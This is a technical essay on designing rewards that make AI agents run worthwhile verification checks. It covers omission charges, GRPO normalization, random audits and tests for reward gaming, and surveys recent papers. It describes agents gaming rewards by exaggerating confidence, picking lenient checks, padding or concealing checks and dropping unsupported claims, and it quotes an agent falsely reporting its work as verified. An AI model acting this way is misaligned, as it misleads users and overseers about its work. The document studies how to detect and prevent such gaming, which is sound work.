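Before penalizing a system for skipping a check, the designer has to establish that the system could have run it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen et al., 2026) describes a program that reviews an agent's finished work by running checks on it. The program distinguishes unavailable checks, which the environment offers no way to run, from failed checks, which crashed or timed out. It marks a claim as partly verified if a check was unavailable and as unverified if a check failed, and it counts neither as a pass. A reward for the agent also needs a category for checks that were available but never attempted.

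The system should not be penalized for skipping a check that was unavailable. If the search engine is down, giving the bridge draft still has an average reward of 0.10. A penalty larger than that on unchecked answers would make the system abstain, and the user would lose a useful answer.

A failed check is harder to classify because the system could try again. If each attempt deducts 0.1 and succeeds with probability *s*, getting a result takes an average deduction of 0.1/*s*. Retrying is worthwhile if this average is below 0.47, which requires *s* to be above about 21%. A system that gives up when *s* is higher than that has omitted a worthwhile check.

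The environment should determine which category applies, since a system could avoid the penalty by sending a query that is bound to fail. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) found search agents sending blank queries and queries with mismatched tags, and a designer can treat these as omissions. A designer can also treat it as an omission when a system uses up its budget on trivial calls and has too little left for the important check.

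A grader needs the log to tell whether a check took place. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built a grader that can determine, for instance, whether an assistant consulted a bank account before reporting a total. They compared it with human judgments on 411 criteria about how agents had worked. It scored 0.97 on F1, which here measures how well a grader finds unmet criteria, while another grader that could not read the log scored 0.90.

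### Relying on the payoffs alone

With accurate payoffs and a deduction of 0.1 for the bridge check, a system that omits the check already loses 0.37 on average. But in 70 cases out of 100, the unchecked draft is right and earns 1, which is more than the 0.9 that a system can earn after the deduction.

*Beyond Outcome Reward* questions whether rewarding the final answer is enough to teach good searching. The deficiencies it counts include answering from memory when the question needs outside information, repeating searches, and making invalid ones. Runs with these deficiencies retrieved less of the relevant evidence and produced fewer right answers. That doesn't show that the reward was at fault, because difficult questions may cause both these deficiencies and wrong answers.

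The usual form of GRPO gives a more definite reason for concern. Suppose the algorithm samples eight responses with the same draft, and four of them run the check and get the same verdict. The table shows how much higher the reward is for the four responses that run the check than for the other four, before and after the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

| Case | Share of questions | Difference in reward | Difference after division |
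|---|---|---|---|
| The check catches a wrong draft | 27% | +1.9 | +2 |
| The check confirms the draft | 66% | −0.1 | −2 |
| The check rejects a right draft | 7% | −1.1 | −2 |
| Average | | +0.37 | −0.92 |

Because the division erases the size of each gap, only the number of wins and losses counts. Checking loses in 73 questions out of 100, so training discourages it even though it raises the average reward. The effect is weaker when the responses contain different drafts. Still, a designer who sees a system skipping worthwhile checks should remove the division before adding a penalty for skipping them.

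### A flat charge

A flat omission charge deducts the same amount whenever the system does not run the check. This has the same effect on the system's choice as lowering the check's price by that amount, because running the check avoids the charge. With a price of 0.5, checking earns 0.07 and answering at once earns 0.10, so any charge above 0.03 makes the system run the check. Once the charge exceeds the price, the system runs every affordable check, including those that cannot change its decision.

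*Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) implements this kind of reward as a bonus. Its agents receive an extra 0.1 if they used at least one tool and their answer earned some credit. A right answer given without a tool gets no bonus, which amounts to a penalty for not using one. The agents may make up to eight tool calls on a mathematics problem and ten on other questions, but one call is enough for the full bonus, so they have an incentive to make whichever call is easiest.

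By contrast, Yan and colleagues gave a bonus for using tools only when a question needed them. This reduced tool use from 80.5% to 74.7% on SimpleVQA, an easier set of questions about images, and raised it from 71.4% to 94.0% on the harder LiveVQA. A flat penalty can't do both because it discourages tool use on every question.

### A charge equal to regret

The designer can instead penalize the system in proportion to what it loses, on average, by omitting the check. Let V be the average payoff of following the best plan from this point, and Q(*a*) the average payoff of taking action *a* now and following the best plan afterwards. The regret of *a* is V − Q(*a*), which is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. The penalty is *k* times the regret, where *k* is any positive number.

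This charge never changes which policy is best. Each action lowers the payoff that the system can still expect by exactly its regret, and the results of checks leave that expectation unchanged on average. A policy's average payoff over a whole episode is therefore

V at the start − expected sum of regrets

and with the charge it becomes

V at the start − (1 + *k*) × expected sum of regrets

The penalty lowers the reward of every policy except those with no regret. If the designer penalizes omitted checks but not other mistakes, the best policy still receives no penalty and no other policy's reward increases, so the best policy remains optimal.

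In the bridge example with *k* = 1 and a price of 0.1, answering at once earns 0.10 − 0.37 = −0.27, and the gap between checking and answering doubles from 0.37 to 0.74. At a price of 0.5, the regret of answering is zero, so there is no charge. The charge also counteracts the problem with GRPO. Responses that check now earn more than those that don't even in the 66 cases out of 100 where the check confirms the draft, which raises the number of cases that favor checking from 27 to 93.

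None of the training methods described so far uses a regret charge, probably because somebody has to supply the probabilities needed to calculate regret. The system's own stated confidence could be used, but an overconfident system would then be charged too little, and a system that had skipped the check could avoid the charge by exaggerating its confidence. If it claimed a belief of 0.90 instead of 0.70, the check would appear to be worth 0.09, less than its price, and the charge of 0.37 would disappear. A quadratic confidence score deducts only 0.04 on average for that exaggeration, so the deduction would have to be more than nine times larger to outweigh the avoided charge.

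The other candidate is an estimate fitted to past results, which causes trouble when the system has more information than the designer. Suppose the designer knows only that drafts are right 70% of the time on a class of questions. The system can separate these questions into an easy half, where drafts have a 0.95 chance of being right, and a hard half, where they have a 0.45 chance. On the easy questions the check is worthless, but a charge of 0.37 for skipping it lowers the reward for answering from 0.85 to 0.48. The system would therefore learn to run the check and ignore the result, which earns 0.75.

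The designer could also measure the regret by scoring the same questions with and without the check. At a belief of 0.70, estimating the difference of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 90 questions. These have to be different questions about which the system is equally unsure, because repeating one question with the same draft shows only whether that draft is right, not how likely it was to be right.

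### Judging omissions by hindsight

When the truth becomes known during training, a designer can penalize only the omissions that turned out to matter. This can make the system run checks that aren't worthwhile. In the bridge example, the check isn't worthwhile overall, but it would have helped in the 27 cases out of 100 where it would have caught a wrong draft. In each of these, it would have saved 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, after the 0.5 deducted for running it. If the penalty equals this saving, it averages 0.27 × 1.5 = 0.405 over all cases, and the reward for answering at once falls to −0.305, so the system runs the check.

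The charge is too high because it leaves out the cases where skipping the check was right. In 66 of those cases, the check would have confirmed the draft and wasted 0.5. In the other 7, it would have rejected a correct draft, losing 1.5 including the price. Counting only the cases where skipping was wrong makes the check look valuable at prices well above 0.47. If the charge also covers abstentions, the system will run the check at any price up to about 0.74.

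A two-sided version removes this bias by also crediting the system whenever the check would have made things worse. Over 100 questions at a price of 0.5, the charges total 40.5 and the credits 43.5, for a net credit of 0.03 per question. Answering at once, the right choice here, then earns 0.13 and checking earns 0.07, which is twice the original margin. This version doesn't need anyone's probabilities, but the designer has to run the omitted check on every training question where the system skipped it. It also doesn't help under GRPO's division, because it doubles the gap in every case without changing which choice earns more.

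*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses hindsight to identify both missing and unnecessary searches in a search agent's reasoning, which it splits into steps. A step counts as an under-search if the agent did not search and a second model finds the step false, and as an over-search if the agent searched but gives the same answer when asked without the search. An agent whose answer is correct and properly formatted earns a bonus proportional to its share of steps with neither fault. Wu and colleagues do not penalize unsearched steps that are correct but incomplete, because doing so pushes agents to search for things they know.

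This scheme ignores both the resources a search uses and the probability that the model was right. It also counts a search that confirms the draft as wasted, which would be a mistake in the bridge example. A correct draft would earn the full bonus if unchecked and none if checked, so the bonus would favour skipping the check. The results suggest a similar imbalance. Over-searching fell from more than 27% of search steps under earlier methods to 2.3%, but even in the best case, 29% of the steps taken without a search were still wrong.

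Judging an omitted check in hindsight also requires knowing what it would have returned. A designer can rerun a database query, but may be unable to find out what a user would have replied last week. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies how to judge decisions when nobody observes the option not taken. A decision-maker and an adviser compete to be judged the better informed, and an observer sees only the results of the decision-maker's choices. With two options, no scoring rule that reliably identifies the better-informed agent can secure more than half of the best achievable welfare. Choosing at random already achieves half. The result concerns a contest between two agents, so it doesn't carry over directly to training, but it suggests caution about any reward that relies on guesses at unobserved results, since agents may choose actions that look good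 in the comparison.

### Scoring by the omitted check's result

If the designer can run the check but never learns the truth, they could run it after the system has answered and treat the verdict as the truth. An unchecked bridge draft would then earn 1 with probability 0.66 and −2 with probability 0.34, an average of −0.02 instead of 0.10.

When the check's errors are random and their rate is known, the designer can correct for them. If the check is wrong 10% of the time, for example, the designer can score a "right" verdict as 1.375 and a "wrong" one as −2.375. A right draft then averages the intended reward of 0.9 × 1.375 − 0.1 × 2.375 = 1, and a wrong draft averages the intended −2.

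Errors in the check that the system can predict are a more serious problem. Suppose many websites credit the bridge to a famous engineer. The system gives this name only a 0.2 chance of being right, but expects the search to confirm it 95% of the time. The famous name earns 0.85 on average without the correction and 1.19 with it. Either way, it earns more than the better draft, although the user would lose 1.40 on average by receiving it. The reward encourages answers that the check will pass, so a system that has learned the check's mistakes can exploit them.

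*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses this treatment where it is relatively safe. Its agents write code together with a proof that the code meets a specification. They can run an audit that looks for constructs that evade the proof checker or for tampering with the specification. The same audit runs automatically on every submission, and its verdict is final. The audit follows fixed rules, so it leaves less room for predictable errors than a web search does. The agents have little reason to run it before submitting, because a failed submission does not end the episode and only the best submission counts.

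### Assuming the worst

Another response is to treat any omitted check as though it had proved the draft wrong. Answering with a check omitted then earns −2, so the system has to run every affordable check before it answers. With three independent sources at 0.1 each, it would consult all three unless the first two both returned "wrong", when it would abstain. It would earn 0.39 on average, compared with 0.478 under the best plan. With ten sources it would abstain at once, because the required checks would cancel the whole point that a right answer earns.

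Sanayei and colleagues apply a rule like this in their grader, which marks a criterion as unmet if it runs out of budget before reaching a verdict. This makes sense for a grader that shouldn't pass work it hasn't examined. But if the same rule is applied to the agent's own checks, the length of the designer's list determines how much checking the agent does.

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) requires only enough checks to justify a conclusion. Its agents review records such as software vulnerability reports. Before the review starts, PRIME fixes the combinations of checks that would support each possible conclusion. For example, a company might accept a report that has a description and either a link to a published advisory or both a severity rating and a reviewed advisory. A separate program records the results and refuses a conclusion if the agent hasn't completed any of the combinations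 that support it. The program can also tell the agent which checks could still support a stronger conclusion, or run them itself when the agent stops. If a check is certified as unavailable, the program drops the combinations that depend on it.

The table shows results for one model on 480 tasks. The score is out of 100 and gives credit only for conclusions that the source records support.

| Version | Unjustified conclusions | Average score |
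|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the requirements and its results | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| Program refuses unjustified conclusions | 0% | 30.1 |
| Program also suggests further checks | 0% | 45.5 |
| Program also runs the remaining checks | 0% | 59.2 |

The program enforced the same rules that defined a justified conclusion, so the zeros follow from the design and the scores are more informative. Refusal alone lowered the average score, because agents that could not report a strong conclusion often settled for a weak one instead of running another check. Most of the gain came from suggesting checks and then running them automatically. The highest possible score on these tasks was 59.2.

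PRIME is a control on a finished agent rather than a training reward, and it works best when checks are exact and take few resources. When Khosravi and Huo replaced some checks with a language model's reading of a text, 4.6% of conclusions were unjustified. Requiring a second judgment to agree cut this to 0.8%. PRIME's rule also ignores confidence and how much a check deducts from the reward. In the bridge example, it would permit an answer only after a "right" verdict, which is the best policy when the deduction is 0.1. At 0.6, the system would abstain, although an unchecked answer is worth 0.10.

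### Penalizing actions instead of omissions

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) advise designers to penalize an agent only for what it does, not for what it fails to do. An agent penalized for unproductive steps can avoid the penalty by taking no steps, which they call the inaction trap. In one experiment, they trained a theorem-proving model with a penalty for failed steps and no reward for success. Its success rate fell to nearly zero in all three runs.

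Their own penalties still discourage omitted checks, because they apply to actions that should have come after a check. An agent loses reward for submitting a change it hasn't tested or overwriting a file it hasn't read. In the bridge example, this would mean penalizing unchecked answers but not abstentions. The trap can still occur. At a price of 0.6, checking earns −0.03 and answering at once earns 0.10, so a penalty above 0.10 makes abstaining the best choice. Penalizing unchecked abstentions too would not help, because a penalty above 0.13 would make the system run the overpriced check.

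Li and Shi meant their penalties for rules that must be followed whether or not they affect the outcome, such as completing a bank's security questions before discussing an account. A fixed penalty suits such rules because they should apply at any level of confidence. The bridge check matters only because it can affect the answer, and the payoffs already account for that effect.

The evidence for rules of the first kind is encouraging. On a set of command-line tasks, penalties reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions roughly tripled. With or without the penalties, the agent solved only around a tenth of the tasks, so it is unclear how they would affect a more capable agent. In software repair, agents rewarded for running tests and penalized for untested edits ran many more tests but still fixed essentially no bugs.

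Poorly chosen rules did harm in simulated airline customer service, where a general rule to confirm before acting led the agent to avoid the risky calls altogether. Rules taken from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this problem but did no better on average than rewarding the outcome alone.

Two further experiments are relevant to penalizing omitted checks. In one, an agent could write to a protected file only after reading an access file and requesting permission; otherwise the write silently failed. The agent never tried reading the access file, so no reward or penalty could teach it to, but a single demonstration fixed the problem. In the other, a language model replaced the fixed rule for detecting violations. It caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false alarms. The agent trained on the model's judgments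 committed 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 under the fixed rule. Both results came from small models. They suggest demonstrating a check before penalizing its absence, and using the log rather than a model's judgment to detect the omission.

### Random audits when nobody learns the truth

For some questions, the designer never finds out whether an answer was right, and it isn't practical to run the check on every one. The designer can instead audit some answers at random. Suppose an answer earns 1 if no audit refutes it and loses F if one does, while abstaining earns 0. An audit repeats the check and returns the same verdict that the system saw, or would have seen had it run the check.

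A system that runs the check first and gives its draft only after a "right" verdict is never refuted. At a price of 0.1 it earns 0.66 − 0.1 = 0.56. A system that skips the check is refuted whenever an audit takes place and the verdict is "wrong". If the share of answers audited is α, it earns

1 − α × 0.34 × (1 + F)

At an audit rate of one in four, checking is better when 0.085 × (1 + F) exceeds 0.44, so F must be above about 4.2. The table gives the minimum F for other audit rates. It also covers audits that use an independent source, which sometimes refute an answer that the system's own check confirmed.

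| Share of answers audited | F if the audit repeats the verdict | F if the audit uses an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| One in two | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| One in four | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| One in ten | 11.9 | 16.6 |

Economists have studied the same trade-off between the size of a penalty and the number of audits. Ertemel (2026), in *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, considers people who may exaggerate their claims on a limited fund. An audit reveals the truth perfectly, and deterring a false claim requires an audit probability of at least

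gain / (gain + sanction)

In the bridge example, a system that receives a "wrong" verdict and gives its draft anyway gains 1 if it is not audited. With one audit in four, the formula gives a sanction of 3. The required F is higher because it must also offset the deduction for running the check.

Very rare audits with a very large penalty could work in theory but could cause problems in training. If one answer in a hundred were audited, F would need to be about 128, but audits would refute only one unchecked answer in roughly 300. The penalty would therefore seldom occur in training, and the earlier experiments with large penalties for wrong answers suggest that the model might respond by abstaining on everything. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would be especially harmful here, because the size of F would hardly matter in most groups.

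An F of 4.2 is also only just enough to make the system run the check at a price of 0.1. To make the system run it at any price up to its value of 0.47, F would have to be about 8.5. But one right draft in ten would fail an audit, so with an F that high, a system with a belief of 0.95 would also run the check at a price of 0.1, even though the check would have no value to the user. A single penalty can't be correct for every level of confidence. Audits also reward answers that the check would pass, which is the same weakness as scoring by the omitted check's result.

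The designer can choose which answers to audit as well as how many. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) analyses a decision-maker who relies for test results on an agent who always wants the same decision. Its main example is the American system for allocating donated livers, which ranks patients by a score based on laboratory tests. Hospitals must update the score on a schedule and may also update it voluntarily. They tend to report changes promptly when these raise a patient's priority and to delay reporting those that lower it.

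In one model, the agent can run a test that nobody requested and report the result only if it is favourable. The decision-maker can't tell a hidden result from a test that was never run. When the temptation to do this is strong enough, the decision-maker's best policy is to request a new test more often after earlier reports have favoured the agent's preferred decision.

When an AI system is trained to have its answers accepted, its designer should audit confident answers more often. If avoiding scrutiny helps the system get its answers accepted, it is more likely to exaggerate its confidence than to express doubt. A check is worth less when honest confidence is high, but an audit also tests whether the confidence is honest. Where every check goes through a logged tool, the designer can see unfavourable results directly, so hidden results are mainly a problem when checks leave no record.

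### Rewarding disclosure

A system that omits a check can at least tell the user. If it labels the bridge draft as unchecked, a user who can run the search for 0.1 will run it and earn 0.47 on average, instead of relying on the draft and earning 0.10.

The scoring guide for coding agents in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) takes disclosure into account. On a scale from 0 to 4, an agent scores 4 if its claims about testing match what it did, 1 if it claims to have finished but did not verify the work, and 0 if its claims contradict the visible evidence. Graders should not heavily penalize an agent that made a reasonable attempt, stated which checks it did and did not run, and did not claim to have fully solved the problem.

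An omission charge can undermine such a rule. If the system loses 0.2 for an omission it admits and nothing for one it conceals, training will favour concealment. By Ertemel's formula, a penalty of 1 for a false claim would remove this advantage if the designer audited at least one claim in six. Ertemel assumes a perfect audit, which is more realistic here than for the answer itself, because a complete log shows whether the system ran the check. Comparing every claim with the log may take so little effort that sampling is unnecessary.

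Disclosing that a check was not run doesn't give the system a reason to run it. A system that labels all its work as untested makes accurate claims without testing anything, so the rewards for the answer have to make testing worthwhile.

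## Testing the trained system and finding how it games the reward

A system can earn a high average reward without having learned when a check is worth running. In the bridge example, a system that always runs the check and follows the verdict earns 0.47, the same as the best plan. The difference appears only when the figures change. If running the check deducts 0.6 from the reward, for example, a system that always checks earns 0.13 less per question than one that answers at once.

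### Changing one figure at a time

The designer needs test questions that the system did not see in training and whose answers the designer knows, a log of every check, and control over how reliable the checks are. One way to control reliability is to replace the search engine with a program that looks up the true answer and returns a false verdict at a chosen rate. The prompt should state the penalty for each check, the reward for each outcome, and the check's reliability, because the system can't respond to a change it can't detect.

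The designer then varies one figure at a time and keeps the others at their original values. The table shows the best action in the bridge example as each figure changes.

| Figure varied | Answer at once | Check first | Abstain at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the check | Above 0.47 | Below 0.47 | Never |
| Wrong-answer penalty | Below 0.63 | 0.63 to 17.7 | Above 17.7 |
| Accuracy of the check | Below 62% | Above 62% | Never |
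| Probability that the draft is right | Above 0.89 | 0.27 to 0.89 | Below 0.27 |

For the last row, the designer has to group the questions by how often the system's drafts turn out to be right.

Changing two figures together can hide a failure. If the penalty for each check and the penalty for a wrong answer both rise, and the system checks more often, the result doesn't show whether it is ignoring the penalty for checking. Changing figures separately also reveals partial learning. For example, a system may check less as the penalty for each check rises, but check just as often when the verdict is barely better than a coin toss. It has learned to limit its checks but not to consider how reliable they are.

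Mistakes near the switching points lose little reward. Skipping the check loses only 0.02 when the penalty for checking is 0.45, but 0.42 when the penalty is 0.05. The designer should therefore weight each departure from the prediction by its regret instead of counting departures.

### Measures to report together

The table compares six policies over 100 questions, using the original figures. The lenient check in the last row confirms 99% of right drafts and 90% of wrong ones, also with a penalty of 0.1.

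| Policy | Questions answered | Answers that are right | Wrong answers | Checks run | Average payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check and follow the verdict | 66 | 95% | 3 | 100 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Answer without checking | 100 | 70% | 30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Check and ignore the verdict | 100 | 70% | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Abstain every time | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Repeat the same check three times | 66 | 95% | 3 | 300 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
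| Use the lenient check | 96 | 72% | 27 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the first policy from the one that runs the same check three times. A system can also raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest questions, so the share of questions answered should be reported with it. That share is highest for the two policies that ignore the evidence. The number of wrong answers is lowest for the system that never answers. Spending on checks is zero for that system and for one that submits every draft unchecked.

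Regret combines all of these, but it doesn't show what went wrong. A system that ignores the verdict and one that always abstains both have a regret of 0.47, although the first answers too often and the second too rarely. Any mistake in the payoffs also carries over into the regret. If a wrong answer really loses the user 20 points instead of 2, a policy with no measured regret may be doing serious harm.

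The designer should count harmful errors separately and by severity. Detecting rare errors takes a large test, because a system that makes a harmful error on 3% of questions has about a 5% chance of making none in a test of 100 questions.

### A planner with the same information

Measuring regret requires a planner to compare the system with. A planner given the truth would earn 0.70 without running any checks. Compared with that planner, even the best policy available to the system has a regret of 0.23 per question, and every check counts as a waste. A fair planner has only the information the system had when it acted: the draft, the results so far, the remaining budget and the relevant probabilities. AMV-Guard used an exact planner of this kind.

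The designer can separate two causes of regret by running the fair planner twice, first with the system's stated probabilities and then with probabilities corrected against the test results. If a system states a 0.95 chance of being right when only 70% of its drafts are, skipping the check has no regret under the stated probabilities and a regret of 0.37 under the corrected ones. All of this regret comes from overconfidence, which the designer should correct before changing the reward deducted for a check. If regret is large even under the stated probabilities, the system's choices don't follow from those probabilities.

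### Signs of the common failures

| Failure | How it shows | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding checks | Errors on questions where the check was worth its price | Set the price to zero |
| Padding with checks | The number of checks rises but the decisions stay the same | Reverse the verdicts |
| Abstaining too readily | Withheld drafts are often right | Require an answer after each abstention |
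| Repeating useless checks | More budget brings more checks but no more right answers | Double the budget |
| Making fewer claims | A larger share of claims has support, but the answer covers less | Score the answer against a fixed list of required points |

A system that still avoids the check when there is no penalty for requesting it has probably not learned to use the result, so lowering the penalty in training won't be enough. Agents trained with a uniform penalty for searching may have had this problem.

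Padding, where the system requests checks it doesn't use, is hard to see in the log because useful checks often confirm the draft answer too. Testers can expose it by reversing the verdicts that the checks return. If the system still gives its draft answer after a reversed verdict, it was not using the check.

Zong and colleagues required guesses after abstentions in this way. In the bridge example, a system that has already run the check abstains too often if the drafts it withholds are right more than two thirds of the time. If it abstained without running the check, the limit is 27%, because above that, running the check would have earned a higher expected reward than abstaining. Both limits apply to groups of questions about which the system is equally unsure, since an average over easy and hard questions can mislead.

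The designer should count checks from the log rather than rely on the system's description of what it did. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose page request returned only an introductory fragment. The agent still stated an item's position in a list, added an unsupported location and said, "I've got everything verified now."

### Checks that miss errors

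A complete log of real checks doesn't show that the checks were any good. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten terminal agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. For each attempt, other language models identified when the agent first had a complete solution and recorded what its later checks concluded. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh system and ran the official tests, so that they could compare the agent's verdict with the results.

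| Measure | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| Solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which it found an error | 61.4% |
| Reported errors where the solution was in fact wrong | 92.7% |
| Right solutions that passed its checks | 90.3% |
| Solutions passing its checks that were right | 51.5% |
| Detected errors that it repaired | 49.4% |

A bonus for checking would go to nearly every attempt, good or bad, so it would mostly cancel out under GRPO. A bonus for passing one's own checks would be worse, since almost half of the solutions that passed were wrong. A solution that passed therefore had just over a one-half chance of being right, which is below the two-thirds threshold for answering in the bridge example.

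The checks were still useful. A check that passes 90% of right drafts and 39% of wrong ones would be worth 0.30 in the bridge example, compared with 0.47 for the original check. On average, the agents' final solutions were right 25.4 percentage points more often than their first complete ones. Agents that repaired more of the errors they found also had higher final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98, though more capable models would probably do better on both measures anyway.

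Luo and colleagues then tried to improve the checks themselves. A small model wrote a solution, and a stronger model then checked and repaired it. The researchers kept the successful attempts and trained the small model to imitate only the stronger model's part. Three models trained this way solved 10 to 17 percentage points more tasks than before. On tasks they could solve both before and after training, they made 1.5% to 17% fewer tool calls. A reward based on the number of checks would have fallen even though the models had improved.

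### Querying a source that has failed

A system can also identify a check as useless and still run it again. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool and up to eight actions per question. In some runs the tool failed throughout and returned paragraphs about unrelated questions. In others it recovered after one to three failures, so giving up at the first bad result was not always right. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether it was useful. The original agent never saw this exchange.

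The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it was right on 114.

A short calculation shows why the agents should have stopped. Suppose there is an even chance that the source has failed for good, a working source returns something useful half the time, a useful result adds 1 to the payoff, and each query deducts 0.05. After three useless results, the chance that the source still works is 11%, so the expected gain from another query is 0.056, slightly more than the deduction. After a fourth, the chance is 6% and the expected gain is 0.029, so the agent should stop.

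The success rate did not show that the agents were timing their answers by the budget. Telling three small models that they had eight actions made them answer, mostly on the eighth. They succeeded about as often as they did under a rule that forced an answer after five useless results, or more often. When the researchers doubled the budget, the models told their budget moved their answers to the sixteenth action. They made about twice as many calls to a failing source, with no gain in success. Under the forced rule, doubling the budget did not change the stopping point.

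To test whether useless results cause an agent to stop, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step in two groups. In the first, every result so far had been useless, while in the second, the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. An agent that stops because useless results are accumulating will answer more often in the first group. Without extra instructions, the four general-purpose open-weight models they tested answered less often in the first group.

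The three small models still waited for the deadline when the prompt stated a penalty of 0.05 per call. Reinforcement learning on outcomes alone did not fix the problem either. Search-R1, a search agent trained that way, used its whole budget on 45% of questions when its source had failed. Neither result shows what training with a penalty would do, but a bonus for each search would reward an agent for these useless queries.

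The failures were artificial, and the limit of five worked for sources that recover after at most three failures. A real search engine would need a different limit.

### Spending the budget on the wrong records

An agent can use all its checks and still miss the one that matters. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories from earlier work and let them inspect the source records behind two of them. One memory warned against repeating a discount that had gone badly. In some episodes a newer record had withdrawn the warning, but an agent could learn this only by inspecting that memory's record. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount attractive again.

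Every agent used both checks, so a reward for using the full budget would have given every episode the same credit. In the main experiment, with six models, agents inspected the record behind the warning in 20% of episodes. When the warning was out of date, 77.3% of decisions still followed it. When the experimenter replaced one of the agent's two choices with the right record, decisions consistent with the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, a gain of 74 percentage points, which shows that the agents used the correction when they saw it.

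The 74 points do not measure regret, because the replacement relied on knowing which record mattered. The agents could not tell whether the warning was out of date, and inspecting its record changed almost nothing when the warning was still valid. So whether skipping the inspection was a mistake depends on how often such warnings expire, which the experiment did not measure.

Nakayashiki also tried telling agents to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the options under consideration, without identifying the record. In a version with three such memories, one of them out of date, this instruction raised the number of decisions matching the newer record from 16 to 150 out of 150. The agents evidently had enough information to choose better checks in that setting, though the instruction would help less if the outdated memory did not concern the tempting option. A larger budget also reduced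 the problem. Agents that could inspect four of the six records chose the right one in 88.7% of episodes.

### Choosing a lenient check

If a system's reward depends on which check it chooses, it can pick one that rarely finds fault. The lenient check in the earlier table confirms 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 96.3% of drafts, against 66% for the honest one. Suppose the reward treats the check's verdict as the truth, so a confirmed answer earns 1. After deducting 0.1 for the check, a system that follows the verdict earns 0.56 with the honest check and 0.86 with the lenient one. But the user gets 0.47 with the honest check and 0.05 with the lenient one, which is less than the 0.10 from not checking.

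Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define a general condition that rules this out. They consider a process that works out the reward from what happens during the episode, while the system is already trying to maximize it. Let *h* be a complete history of actions and observations, and let R(*h*) be the reward function that the process arrives at after *h*, averaged over any remaining uncertainty. The process is unriggable if

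Σ P(*h*, given policy π) × R(*h*)

is the same for every policy π, starting from any point in the episode. The system can still learn which reward is correct, but it cannot push the result in a chosen direction on average.

In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what one parent advises. Banking is the easier way to earn reward. If the mother would certainly recommend banking and the father medicine, the child decides the outcome by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If both parents would give the same answer and the child does not yet know it, asking either one only reveals that answer.

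Treating the chosen check's verdict as the truth fails the condition. The bridge draft is worth 0.10, but its score averages −0.02 if the system picks the honest check and 0.89 if it picks the lenient one.

The designer can restore the condition by scoring the draft on the probability that it is right, given the verdict. After the lenient check, that probability is either 0.720 or 0.189. Weighted by how likely each verdict is, these average to the original 0.70, as do the probabilities after the honest check. The draft's score therefore averages 0.10 whichever check the system runs. The system also earns more overall with the honest check, because it leads to better decisions. Like the earlier correction for a check's random errors, this fix works only if the error rates are known and the system can't predict the errors.

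A system can still manipulate an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin flip. Before the flip, it can choose to swap its goals so that it earns its reward when the other side wins. Each goal remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the program will choose the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. They therefore define a stronger condition, uninfluenceability, under which the correct reward depends only on facts that the system can learn about but not change. Scoring against a known answer meets this condition. A check that the designer fixes in advance can meet it too, though the system can still exploit the check's predictable errors.

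The designer can detect leniency by planting wrong drafts and counting how many the system's chosen checks reject. Of 20 wrong drafts, the honest check would reject about 18 and the lenient one about 2.

Leniency deserves particular attention because *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that a verifier that accepts too much damages training more than one that rejects too much, given the same amount of error. The damage may also appear late. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulated training with different initial shares of hacked responses, which are wrong responses that the verifier rewards. With a share of 0.1, correctness and the verifier's reward both rose during training. With 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and with 0.5 it fell throughout. A system could therefore pass a test early in training and fail it later, so the designer should repeat the planted-error test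 as training proceeds. *The Verification Horizon* also warns that a system can outgrow its verifier and recommends developing the two together.

### Making fewer claims

If the system is rewarded for the share of its claims that have support, it can also cheat by deleting unsupported claims. Suppose a report makes ten claims and the system has found support for six. Deleting the other four raises the share from 60% to 100% without any further checking.

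In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) looked for this behaviour in an agent that builds prediction models and gives reasons for its design choices. When the agent claims that an input matters, the verifier removes that input, retrains the model and measures how much performance falls. The basic version of the verifier uses the average fall per claim as the score. Suppose the agent makes eight claims, and removing the input lowers performance by 0.04 for four of them and has no effect for the other four. The score is then 0.02, and the agent can raise it to 0.04 by dropping the four claims that had no effect.

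They first tested whether the verifier influenced the agent's search for a good design at all. Their pressure ratio is the average amount the verifier's score adds to the objective, divided by the standard deviation of the model's accuracy over the run. In the original setup the ratio was between 0.007 and 0.089, so finding no gaming there would prove little. They then raised the verifier's weight until the ratio reached about 64 on one dataset, but the number of claims still did not fall consistently.

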